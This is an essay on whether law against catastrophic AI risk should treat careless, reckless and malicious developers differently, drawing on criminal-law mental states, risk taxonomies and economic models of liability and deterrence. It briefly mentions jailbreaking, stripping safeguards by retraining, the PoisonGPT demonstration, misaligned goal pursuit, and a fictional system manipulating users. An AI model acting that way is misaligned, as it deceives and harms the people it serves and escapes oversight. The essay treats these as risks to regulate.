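# Should Regulation of Catastrophic AI Risk Distinguish Developers by Intent?

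## What it means to sort developers by intent

AI developers are the people and organisations that train AI models or substantially modify them. Some of their systems could contribute to catastrophes such as pandemics or attacks on power grids, and lawmakers who want to prevent such catastrophes have to decide how much a developer's state of mind should matter. Three developers with equally capable systems could differ in this respect. The first skips its safety tests because its staff forgot to schedule them. The second knows that the tests matter but skips them to release before a rival. The third is building its system to kill large numbers of people.

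A single-category approach applies the same rules to every developer of equally dangerous systems, whatever their aims, while an intent-based approach varies the rules or penalties with those aims. The choice matters practically as well as morally, because a fine that worries a lab racing its competitors may not deter someone bent on mass murder.

### The mental states

Criminal law already has terms for sorting people by intent. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US legislatures, defines four mental states. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five US states whose provisions on mental states show the Code's influence. Strict liability, the last row below, requires no particular mental state.

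| Basis of liability | What it requires | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | A developer trains a model to design a lethal virus because it wants people to die |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | A developer builds a hacking model that is sure to shut down hospitals, and wants only the fee |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A developer reads test results showing that its model helps novices make nerve agents, and releases it |
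| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | A developer never thinks to check its chemistry model for weapons knowledge |
| Strict liability | The harm and its cause are enough, without any fault | A developer pays for damage its model did, although it ran every test a careful lab would run |

The four mental states are ranked, and proof of a higher one satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who needs only recklessness can win with evidence of purpose. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. Two other provisions are relevant to AI. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise, which makes deliberately avoiding the facts less useful as a defence. A conditional purpose also counts as a purpose, so an extortionist who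 builds a self-spreading cyberweapon to release only if the ransom goes unpaid still acts with purpose.

The Model Penal Code's ladder of culpability does not include "malicious." According to H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a casebook page, the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop the word because it has no fixed meaning. Sorting developers by intent requires one, and the natural choice is to define malice by purpose. A malicious developer builds or modifies an AI system in order to cause harm. A careless developer does not want harm but takes too little care to prevent it. A reckless developer is a careless one who knows of a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason.

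"Without good reason" matters because the Code requires that the risk be unjustifiable as well as substantial, and that ignoring it be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The racing lab will probably argue that its risk was justified because a less scrupulous rival would otherwise have got there first. Civil law sets a lower bar, since an ordinary failure to take reasonable care can be enough for damages. The University of Iowa's *Introduction to Tort Law* explains that a defendant's reasons also count for less in civil law than in criminal law.

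An oversight is harder to distinguish from recklessness than the opening example suggests. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which applies these concepts to companies that deploy AI, gives launching a high-stakes system without any validation procedure as an example of recklessness. Its example of negligence is milder, a medical diagnosis system trained mostly on data from one demographic group. On that view, the forgetful lab may be reckless, at least if someone there noticed the gap. The answer will often depend on internal documents. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product liability cases have long admitted safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what a company knew or could foresee.

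Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers a developer who foresees that its product will commit a cyberattack and builds in no safeguards. Krook thinks such a developer could be criminally negligent (under the Model Penal Code, someone who foresees the attack would be reckless), but adds that common-law courts hesitate to punish omissions. He therefore proposes strict liability offences for developers where the harm is public or systemic. That would be a large step, because the Model Penal Code confines strict liability to minor violations and to offences in other statutes whose drafters plainly intended it. Strict liability is more familiar in civil law, where the owner of an escaped tiger is liable for the harm it causes no matter how good the cage was.

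### Motive, and whose mind counts

Intent is what a person is trying to bring about, and motive is the reason why. Sorting developers by intent does not mean being lenient with those who have good motives. Someone who trains a model to design a plague because they believe fewer humans would save the biosphere intends mass death, even if they consider their motive noble. Guilt usually depends on intent, while motive serves mainly as evidence and sometimes affects the sentence. In the reverse case, which is more relevant to commercial AI, a lab can be reckless as it rushes to find a cure for cancer.

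Developers also need to be distinguished from operators, who run AI agents (systems that pursue goals with limited human supervision), and from users, who give the instructions. One company can fill all three roles, and several companies can share one role. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes a chain in which one company pretrains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public. A malicious user does not make the developer malicious. If a user jailbreaks a model (gets round its safeguards), the developer can answer that it intended no crime and tried to prevent one. In Krook's analysis, the question then becomes whether the developer foresaw the misuse. But a criminal who downloads a model and retrains it to remove the safeguards has substantially modified it, and so becomes a malicious developer.

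The AI system's own "intent" is a separate matter from the developer's. Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intention could leave harm done through them without liability. They would hold the people who design and use the programs to objective standards such as reasonable care. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. Under either proposal, the developer's state of mind is still that of human beings.

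Lawmakers can also define "intent" so broadly that it no longer distinguishes developers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reads the European Union's AI Act as circular on this point, since a developer can be said to intend any foreseeable outcome. Under such a definition, the forgetful lab and the would-be murderer could both "intend" the same deaths, and the law would in practice put them in the same category.

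### Three places for intent in a law, and the tools available

Intent can affect whom a statute covers, what it requires of them, or how it punishes them. California's SB 53, a law on the AI models that require the most computing power, shows how differently one law can treat intent in these three areas.

Whether SB 53 covers a developer does not depend on the developer's intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law applies to anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, with a further category for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law would therefore cover a doomsday cult that trained a model above the compute threshold, as it would a software company, but not a malicious developer whose model fell below it.

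One of the duties does depend partly on the developer's state of mind. The law bans false or misleading statements but, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's Attorney General may seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes as scaled by severity. Criminal law, by contrast, often grades offences by mental state, so a killing is a more serious offence when the killer intended the death.

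Someone can favour the same coverage rules and duties for all developers, whatever their intent, and still want malicious developers to face much heavier sentences. The apparent disagreement between the two approaches may shrink considerably once people specify which part of the law they are disputing.

The choice of instrument matters too. Three act before any harm occurs:

- A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a system.
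- An audit is an independent inspection of a developer's systems and safety practices.
- An access restriction keeps dangerous models, or the means to build them, away from people without approval.

Others follow the harm, or attach a price to it:

- Damages are money that a court orders the developer to pay to victims.
- Insurance shifts that bill to an insurer in return for a premium, and a legal duty to insure also works in advance, because the insurer can demand precautions.
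- A criminal penalty is a fine or prison term that the state imposes for an offence.

The right tool for preventing a harm might depend on whether someone intends it, as an example from network engineering shows. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish unintended harm (safety) from deliberate attack (security). When random noise corrupts a message, a checksum (a short number computed from the text) reveals the error. But a forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The comparison only partly applies to developers, because a forger attacks someone else's system, while a malicious developer owns the system. Lin and colleagues also stress that the two kinds of failure can occur together. For example, an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car has breached its security, and the crash that follows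 is a safety failure.

### From "error or terror" to a decision tree

The distinction predates current AI laws. The British astronomer Martin Rees made it a theme of *Our Final Century*, his book on the dangers of the twenty-first century. The philosopher A. C. Grayling's review, *Apocalypse Now*, describes the book's subject as threats from "error and terror". In *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks*, Rees (2013) warned that a few individuals could "via error or terror" set off a societal breakdown too sudden for governments to contain.

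Rees also bet that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. He would win whether the cause was an attack or an accident. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400. Covid-19 easily passed the threshold, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, written with Pinker, Rees (2021) explains that they deferred settlement because they could not rule out a laboratory leak.

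*Agential Risks* (Torres 2016) distinguishes error from terror by the intentions behind a catastrophe, though the consequences can be the same. Torres expects that far more people will be able to cause a catastrophe by mistake than will want to cause one deliberately. A single catastrophe can also involve both malice and error. For example, a doomsday cult might accidentally release its pathogen before the day it had chosen for the attack.

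An early scheme for AI, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), sorts dangerous systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and by how: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, as when a system modifies itself. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used this taxonomy as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

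Yampolskiy holds that deliberate malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, and that little can be done about it until creating such a system is a crime. He argues that a designer who wants harm can build in every flaw that might otherwise arise by accident. This supports the claim that the worst deliberate system would be at least as bad as the worst accidental one, but it leaves open how often anyone would build it, which a lawmaker also needs to know. His "on purpose" column also groups hackers who corrupt a finished system with developers who design a bad one.

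In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at Berkeley, raise a different objection, that Yampolskiy's scheme assumes a system's creators share a single intention, when harm may come from many systems built by different people for different ends. They propose a decision tree that starts with large-scale harm to society and asks up to five yes-or-no questions about the creators, sorting every case into one of six types.

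The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. A real example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly knocked more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. If there is such a group, the next question is whether it expected a major impact on society. If it did not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". In one fictional example, a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet.

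Creators who expected a major impact but no substantial risk fall under Type 3, "worse than expected". In the story for this type, an email assistant learns from its users' approval to make them nervous and distrustful of one another. Creators who anticipated a substantial risk but did not intend harm fall under Type 4, which Critch and Russell call "willful indifference". Those who intended harm are either criminals (Type 5) or states (Type 6).

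Type 4 falls between accident and crime, and its story is the most useful of the set for regulators. A company's automated testing system learns to gain users by getting them to cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the business is profitable and there never seems to be a convenient time for a big change. An outside audit finds no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing because the system is too opaque to interpret, and the company carries on. Nobody there wanted to hurt anyone. The company differs from a Type 3 company because it had been warned, and the evidence of this is in the employees' complaints rather than in the software.

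The tree matches the Model Penal Code fairly well. Types 5 and 6 involve purpose, Type 4 covers recklessness and knowledge, and Types 2 and 3 cover negligence along with accidents that no reasonable developer would have foreseen. Type 1 has no single developer whose intent a court could examine. The main mismatch is that the tree does not account for justification, so it puts a developer who accepts a known risk for excellent reasons in the same category as one who accepts it out of indifference.

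*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts catastrophic AI risks by source instead. Its four sources are malicious use (intentional), the AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Only malicious use requires that someone want harm, and that person may be a user rather than the developer.

Critch and Russell classify the racing lab under willful indifference, which describes the lab itself, while Hendrycks and colleagues classify it under the AI race, in which competition pushes companies into releasing unsafe systems. If competitive pressure is the main cause, penalising one lab will achieve less than rules that also bind its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose addressing this source of risk through safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose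 AI.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" proposes measures against malicious use that would also affect developers who mean no harm. It recommends restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable for damage their systems cause. It argues that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice, and gives the example of a research team that openly releases a model with biological capabilities in the hope of saving lives. If many groups have such a model, the least cautious one determines whether a future bioterrorist can get it.

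## How careless and malicious developers respond to penalties

Economists who study law assume that people weigh what they would gain from an act against what they would lose, and ask how the prospect of damages, a fine or prison changes that balance. A careless developer gains nothing from a catastrophe, so the threat of having to pay for the damage can give it a reason to take precautions. The calculation is quite different for a malicious developer, which wants the catastrophe to happen.

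### Why careless developers buy too little safety

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a firm that can spend money on care. Call the spending x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If the accident happens, it does harm H. Society wants the smallest total of spending and expected harm:

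x + p(x)H

Suppose an AI lab's model could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. With no safety spending the chance is 1%, and each $1 billion of spending halves it. (These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.) The expected harm starts at 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The first $1 billion of spending cuts it to $5 billion, and the second cuts it to $2.5 billion. The fourth would save only about $0.6 billion, less than it costs. The best amount to spend is about $2.8 billion, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 0.14%.

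Courts have a similar test for negligence, the Hand formula. *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (Posner, 1985) states that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. If courts applied this test separately to each billion dollars a lab could spend on precautions, they would find a lab that stopped at $1 billion negligent.

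The lab's own calculation differs from society's in two ways. A court might never hold it liable, and it can't pay out more than it owns. If q is the chance that a court holds the lab liable and W is its assets, the lab minimises

x + q · p(x) · min(H, W)

where min(H, W) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose that the lab has $100 billion and a 50% chance of escaping liability. With no safety spending, its expected bill is 1% × 50% × $100 billion, or $500 million. Spending $1 billion on care would halve that bill, saving $250 million. The lab therefore spends nothing.

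A lab certain to lose $500 billion in a catastrophe would spend about $1.8 billion on care, which would leave the chance of catastrophe at 0.29%, still twice the ideal. Shavell shows that, in general, a firm takes the care that would be ideal if the harm were only q · min(H, W). With the numbers used here, a lab spends nothing until that figure passes about $144 billion, then spends another $1 billion each time the figure doubles.

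Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay full damages. Shavell points out that even a large firm may be able to do more harm than it could pay for. Most companies could not pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. If an AI lab that caused one couldn't pay the damages, multiplying them by ten would not help.

A low chance of liability can weaken deterrence as much as a lack of assets. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that could prevent $25,000 of pollution by spending $10,000. The state has only a 5% chance of tracing the pollution. Even a fine that took everything the firm owned would cost it $5,000 on average, so it pollutes. To make up for the 95% chance of escape, the fine would have to be $500,000, which the firm doesn't have.

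This also gives a careless developer a reason to hide evidence. Suppose the lab with $500 billion at stake could halve its chance of liability by keeping no records of worrying test results. It would then cut its spending on care from $1.8 billion to $0.8 billion, and its total expected costs would fall by $1 billion. Shavell notes that criminal law often treats concealment as a crime even when nobody intended the underlying harm, for example when a firm covers up a safety violation.

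Competition makes safety work more expensive for a lab. Suppose each $1 billion of safety work also delays release, so that the lab loses $4 billion of business to a rival. Halving the risk now costs the lab $5 billion, so even the lab with $500 billion at stake spends nothing. Society loses much less than $4 billion from the delay, because the rival gains most of what the lab loses. A rule that delayed both labs equally would remove much of the lab's $4 billion loss.

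### What regulation can add

If the threat of damages won't make a lab careful, a regulator can require care in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that bear on the choice between liability and regulation:

- whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk
- whether the firm could pay fully for the harm
- whether anyone would sue it
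- what each system costs to administer

A lab might be unable to pay for a catastrophe it caused, or the harm might never be traced to it. Both possibilities favour regulation, because a required safety test works the same way regardless of the lab's wealth or whether anyone could later trace the harm.

Firms often know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. In Shavell's accident model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the spread of risks across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone, and the best standard requires the care that would suit a firm of average risk.

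Suppose there are two labs, each with a 1% chance of an accident if it spends nothing on care. An accident at the first could cause $1 trillion of harm, and one at the second $200 billion. The average harm is $600 billion, so the best single standard requires each lab to spend about $2.1 billion on care. That is too little for the first lab and more than four times the right amount for the second. The table shows how the labs respond to different rules, in billions of dollars.

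| Rule | Care by the riskier lab | Care by the other lab | Total care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.8 | 0.5 | 6.15 |
| Liability alone: both labs can pay in full, 80% chance of liability | 2.5 | 0.1 | 6.23 |
| A $2.1 billion standard alone | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.00 |
| The same liability plus a $0.5 billion standard | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.19 |
| Liability alone: each lab has $100 billion, 50% chance of liability | 0 | 0 | 12.00 |

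When the labs can pay, combining regulation with liability works best. The regulator can set a low standard that makes the less risky lab more careful, and the threat of damages leads the other lab to do much more than the standard requires. In the last row, the labs have too little to lose. Adding the $2.1 billion standard would cut the total from $12 billion to $7 billion, but the threat of damages would not contribute to the reduction, because neither lab would do more than the standard required. This matches Shavell's general result that using both is best when liability's incentives are somewhat weak, and that regulation alone does just as well when they are very weak.

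Firms may also misjudge the danger. Shavell extends the model to a case where the regulator knows something about the risk that the firms don't. If firms underestimate the risk, they take even less care than their limited assets would suggest. A lab that believed the worst possible accident would cost $100 billion would spend nothing on safety, even if it expected to pay the full damages. A regulator with better information can correct this. A government may know more about biological weapons than a software company does, for example, though labs probably know more about their own models.

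The cost of running each system is harder to assess. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* suggests that liability may suit very low-probability events better, because developing and enforcing regulations is slow and expensive. This is a good reason not to write a rule for every unlikely accident, but it is a weaker argument against regulating AI catastrophes, because a small chance of an enormous loss can justify an expensive regulator. In the example, a 1% chance still means $10 billion of expected harm.

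An authority can also charge developers for creating a risk, without waiting for harm. Shavell calls this act-based liability. Someone whose act has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm pays $100, whether or not the harm occurs. A lab with no safety spending would owe $10 billion for its 1% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which a company with $100 billion can pay. If the charge fell as the lab reduced the risk, the lab would face the same trade-off as society and would spend $2.8 billion on safety. Punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance also try to make developers pay for risk before a catastrophe. But act-based liability requires the authority to estimate the probability of harm, and nobody can do this with much confidence for AI catastrophes.

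### Why damages don't work on malicious developers

In the accident model, harm is a cost that the developer would prefer to avoid. For a malicious developer, harm is the gain. It spends money to raise the chance of catastrophe, and a larger bill for damages won't make it spend anything on care. A penalty can only work by making the whole project unattractive. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, use a simple rule for this: an offender acts if the gain is greater than the sanction. Adding the chances of success and punishment, and the cost of trying, a malicious developer goes ahead if

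chance of success × value of success − cost of trying > chance of punishment × severity of punishment

Severity here means how bad the punishment would be for that particular person. Suppose an offender values success at 100 points and the attempt itself at −10 points, with a 50% chance of success and a 40% chance of punishment. Life in prison would be worth −150 points to someone who values freedom and 0 to someone who doesn't care about freedom or life.

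| Offender | Expected gain | Cost of trying | Expected punishment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values freedom | 50 | 10 | 60 | −20, gives up |
| Doesn't value freedom or life | 50 | 10 | 0 | +40, goes ahead |
| The same person, with a 5% chance of success | 5 | 10 | 0 | −5, gives up |
| The same person, if trying costs 60 | 50 | 60 | 0 | −10, gives up |

No sentence, however harsh, can change the result in the second row, because any penalty multiplied by zero is still zero. The same person gives up in the last two rows, even though the punishment is the same. An offender who doesn't fear death can still care about wasting years on a plan that fails. Better screening of DNA orders could lower the chance that an AI-designed pathogen gets built, and limits on access to computing power could raise the cost of training a dangerous model.

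This argument has limits. Someone who gives up on a pathogen might turn to a bomb, though a less destructive attack would still be an improvement. Someone who values the attempt itself, perhaps for the publicity, won't mind much if it is likely to fail.

Malice also makes larger harms harder to deter. Shavell observes that someone who aims to cause harm benefits more from greater harm, so the penalty may need to be higher. In the table, doubling the value of success from 100 to 200 would raise the first offender's expected gain from 50 to 100, and that offender would then go ahead despite valuing freedom. By contrast, a larger potential harm gives a careless developer more reason to be careful, at least until the damages exceed its assets.

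Posner gives a reason for treating careless and malicious conduct differently that doesn't depend on who fears prison. Theft takes wealth without creating any, whereas inventing a new product creates wealth, though it can also impose losses on people who never agreed to them. On this view, the law should make a careless AI lab take more care without stopping its work, but a malicious project has nothing worth preserving. A very high penalty is therefore less dangerous when it applies only to malice, because applying it to all harm regardless of fault could deter useful research.

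Posner also explains why criminal law punishes attempts that do no damage. Punishing failed attempts raises the expected penalty for anyone who sets out to commit the crime, so fewer people try. Shavell similarly argues that if the law punished people who shoot at someone only when they hit, it would need a harsher sentence to deter them. For AI, this would mean punishing a developer who trains a model for an attack even if the model is useless.

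### Fines, prison and incapacitation

Polinsky and Shavell (1984) conclude in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* that the state should take an offender's entire wealth in fines before it adds any time in prison. To prove this, they suppose that a law imposes a prison term but leaves the offender with some money. The state could then raise the fine slightly and shorten the sentence just enough to keep the overall threat the same. For example, someone with $30,000 might find a $30,000 fine and one year in prison as bad as a $20,000 fine and two years. Nobody would behave differently, and society would spend less on prison, so the original law can't have been the cheapest way to get that much deterrence.

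The proof assumes that fines cost society nothing, because they only move money from one person to another. This is roughly true of ordinary fines. Taking everything a working AI lab owns might do more harm, since its customers and employees would also suffer.

Prison becomes useful when fines can't deter people enough. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, explains that the fine needed to deter someone may exceed what they own. In his 2003 account, few assets, a good chance of escaping punishment, and a large private gain from the crime each make this more likely, while large expected harm makes a failure to deter more serious.

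Intent matters because intended crimes usually score badly on all four factors. People who plan a crime also plan to get away with it. Shavell cites data in which the rate of imprisonment was about 8% for reported thefts and 42% for murders. Intended harm is also more likely to happen, because someone is trying to cause it. This last point applies less well to catastrophes, because people who try to kill a neighbour often succeed, but nobody who has tried to destroy humanity has succeeded.

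On this account, intent matters mostly as a sign that fines will fail, and fines can fail against careless AI developers for the same reasons. The lab with $100 billion in assets could cause a trillion dollars in harm, which it couldn't pay for. It might also escape liability, and it could gain a great deal by releasing first. Its executives, unlike someone indifferent to life, presumably want to stay out of prison. So the economic case for prison extends to at least some reckless developers, and the threat may work better on them than on the most determined malicious ones.

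However, prison should require fault. Under strict liability, the state would sometimes imprison people who had acted reasonably, and prison is expensive for the state and a hardship for the prisoner. Polinsky and Shavell show that a fault rule can deter equally well without imprisoning these people, if courts can judge fault accurately. This is an argument against Krook's proposal for strict liability offences if they carried prison terms, but a much weaker one if they carried only fines.

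Shavell (1987) argues in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that courts with perfect information would never need to impose a prison sentence. Everyone the threat could deter would obey the law, and punishing the rest would cost money without deterring anybody. Real courts can't tell the two groups apart. In one of Shavell's examples, an act does 100 of harm, and the heaviest possible punishment is as bad for the offender as losing 50. Some people would gain 40 from the act and others 70. A punishment of 40 deters the first group, while the second group commits the crime and is punished. The threat is worthwhile if the first group is large enough. The existence of a few people who can't be deterred is therefore not a reason to reject criminal penalties, which may still stop many others.

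Even when prison doesn't deter people, it can protect the public from them by taking away their means of causing harm, which is called incapacitation. For ordinary crime, this effect could be very large. In a rough calculation that Shavell reports, the 1.93 million people in US prisons in 2000 would each have committed around ten crimes a year if they had been free. These roughly 19 million additional crimes would have nearly doubled the annual total.

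That calculation depends on catching people who would otherwise offend again, but a developer planning a catastrophe may need to succeed only once. Incapacitation therefore has to come before the harm, by denying the person the model, the computing power or the laboratory. Shavell notes that, in principle, incapacitating someone can be justified by how dangerous they are, even if they have done no harm yet. He adds that waiting for a harmful act provides information and makes government abuse less likely. Restricting a person's access to a dangerous model is easier to defend than locking up someone who has done nothing, because it takes away much less.

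Dau-Schmidt (1990), in *An Economic Analysis of the Criminal Law as a Preference-Shaping Policy*, reports critics' complaint that the standard economic model does not easily explain several features of criminal law, including its emphasis on intent and its relative lack of interest in actual harm. He argues that punishment also changes what people want, and that society makes something a crime when the benefits of changing preferences in this way outweigh the costs.

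Dau-Schmidt describes two extreme cases. In one, a person enjoys a crime so much that no sanction will stop them, and society could change their decision only by changing their preferences. In the other, an honest person commits a crime to survive and needs better options. A lab that expects to go bankrupt if it delays a release is closer to the honest person, so moral condemnation alone may not change its decision. Condemnation might work better on a lab that is careless just out of habit. It seems unlikely to change someone who wants millions of people to die.

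### When nobody is left to punish

All of these penalties depend on courts still existing after the harm. If an AI system caused human extinction, no victim could sue the developer and no state could imprison anyone. In the accident model, q falls to zero, so a careless lab has no legal reason to spend anything on preventing extinction.

The lab does have a personal reason to take care, because its own staff would die too. But concern for their own lives may not lead them to take enough care to protect everyone else. If 5,000 staff each valued their own survival at $10 million, they would have $50 billion at stake, well below the $144 billion at which the lab in the earlier example would start to pay for care. Real people also care about their families and the rest of the world, and some would give up a great deal to avoid extinction. They could still take too little care if they underestimated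 the risk.

A malicious developer trying to cause extinction would face punishment only if the attempt failed. The threat of punishment could still deter someone who valued their freedom and thought failure was likely. Once the attempt was under way, though, the prospect of prison would give that person another reason to make sure it succeeded. For both kinds of developer, the law can influence extinction risk only by acting beforehand, through licences, access restrictions, or penalties for dangerous conduct that hasn't yet caused extinction.

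### Whether penalties deter in practice

The models assume that people weigh the consequences of their actions, and Shavell reviews evidence that they do, at least to some extent. Police strikes have led to marked increases in crime, and poisoning declined after improvements in toxicology made it easier to detect. Higher audit rates and penalties have reduced tax evasion. He concludes that a great weight of evidence shows higher expected sanctions reduce violations.

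He also acknowledges studies that found small effects, and two statistical problems make the research hard to interpret. First, crime may fall after imprisonment rises only because the criminals are locked up, which would make deterrence look stronger than it is. Second, places with a lot of crime may respond with harsher sentences, which makes harsh sentences look ineffective. People also respond to the risk of punishment they perceive, and they may misjudge the actual risk.

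Police strikes and toxicology both changed the chance of getting caught without changing the sentences, so they are better evidence about the deterrent effect of certainty than of severity. In the simplest model, certainty and severity are interchangeable, so a 40% chance of five years in prison deters as much as a 10% chance of twenty. But most of the harm of prison may come early, from the shame and shock of going there at all. If someone values the first year at −100 and the second at −50, one certain year has an expected value of −100, while a 50% chance of two years has an expected value of only −75. Shavell thinks many people see prison this way. For them, improving detection will often deter more than lengthening sentences.

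The decline in poisoning is especially relevant to malicious developers because poisoners intend to kill, and many of them also want to get away with it. Some people who intend harm therefore care about being punished. Better ways to trace a harmful model to the people who trained it might deter a criminal group that hoped to enjoy its profits, but they would do little to deter someone who expected to die in the attack.

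Estimating how many malicious developers belong in each group is much harder, partly because criminal records are a biased sample. Posner points out that the criminals we observe are the ones who weren't deterred, so they will seem wilder than the people the law stopped. The same bias affects any study of people who have attempted mass murder, because those who considered it and decided they would probably fail or go to prison mostly left no record.

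## Arguments for and against a single category

Careless and malicious developers respond differently to penalties. This is a reason to treat them differently only if a regulator can tell them apart and the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks. Defenders of a single category doubt that either condition holds.

### The case for one set of rules

The simplest argument for a single category is that a model that can design a pandemic virus could do the same damage whoever trained it. Laws against catastrophe exist to prevent damage, so developers of equally capable models should follow the same rules. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues take a similar position in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, with the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems.

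However, equally capable models have the same worst case but not necessarily the same expected harm, which also depends on how likely that worst case is. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) compares a system built for harm to a weapon, which is likely to hurt someone in any setting. A general-purpose system is more like a hammer, which hurts people when someone misuses it or is careless. If a malicious developer's model had a 20% chance of leading to an attack and a careful lab's had a 0.1% chance, the first model's expected harm would be 200 times as high. The gap shrinks if outsiders can get hold of the careful lab's model, because the lab's good intentions don't limit what a thief does with it. This risk is a strong reason to require the same security from every developer, but a weaker reason to make every rule the same.

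A second argument is that good intentions don't make a system safe. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a well-meaning developer can end up with a system that pursues goals nobody chose. The training reward usually fails to capture everything the developer wants, so the system may meet its stated objective without doing what the developer meant. Training data also can't cover every situation, so the system may behave badly in a new one. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Grey and Segerie (2025), therefore treats misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with human values) as a risk whatever the developer intended. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, adds that a system with no representation of its operator's intent will take whatever route leads to its objective, including routes the operator would have forbidden. If a misaligned system could cause a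 catastrophe, its developer needs strict rules even if the developer means well.

This argument is convincing, but it shows only that well-meaning developers need strict safety rules. Malicious developers might need further measures. Intent also matters after something goes wrong, since a well-meaning developer will normally want to shut down a dangerous system, while a malicious one may let it run.

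A third argument is that some developers fit neither category. The company in Critch and Russell's story of willful indifference doesn't want harm, so it doesn't belong with terrorists, but calling it well-meaning would reward it for ignoring its employees' warnings. Grey and Segerie list this kind of corporate indifference among the factors that worsen every type of AI risk.

The line between accident and misuse is blurred more generally. Martin (2024) surveys existential risks from AI misuse in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. Martin points out that almost nobody wants an existential catastrophe, so mistakes and bad decisions play some part in every scenario that leads to one.

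A law with only two categories doesn't properly cover companies that are willfully indifferent to harm, but criminal law has more categories and can treat these companies as reckless. Getting them to change is harder. Critch and Russell think it is hard to reform a company while its strategy is making money, unless outsiders might expose it or intervene. A penalty for recklessness adds that pressure only if someone can prove what the company knew.

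### Reading intent in advance

After a crime, courts infer intent from what people did, wrote and bought. A regulator that sorts developers before any harm has much less evidence. A group planning an attack can register as a biotech start-up. A company's staff may have different aims, and one malicious insider can be enough to carry out an attack, as in the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a US Army scientist. A company's aims could also change if it is sold after receiving a lenient licence. If regulators can't establish intent reliably, they will often apply intent-based rules to the wrong people.

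One reply is that developers leave more evidence of their aims than users do. François and colleagues note that users' intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time, whereas a system's design and tuning can be examined directly. If someone trains a model on nerve agent recipes and removes its safeguards, the model is evidence of that person's intent. But such evidence can mislead. François and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a model that spreads misinformation, as an example of a system deliberately created to cause harm. The company Mithril Security built it as a demonstration, to warn people how easily a doctored model could pass for a genuine one.

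Sorting developers by intent is even harder when malicious ones are rare. Suppose one of 200 developers of dangerous models is malicious. The regulator tests for intent, perhaps through background checks, interviews and a review of training data. The test catches 80% of malicious developers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and a real test might do worse. The table shows the average result.

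| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 1 | 199 | 200 |
| Flagged | 0.8 | 9.95 | 10.75 |
| Cleared | 0.2 | 189.05 | 189.25 |

The test flags about ten innocent developers and has a one in five chance of missing the malicious one. Of the 10.75 expected flags, only 0.8, or roughly 7%, belong to a malicious developer.

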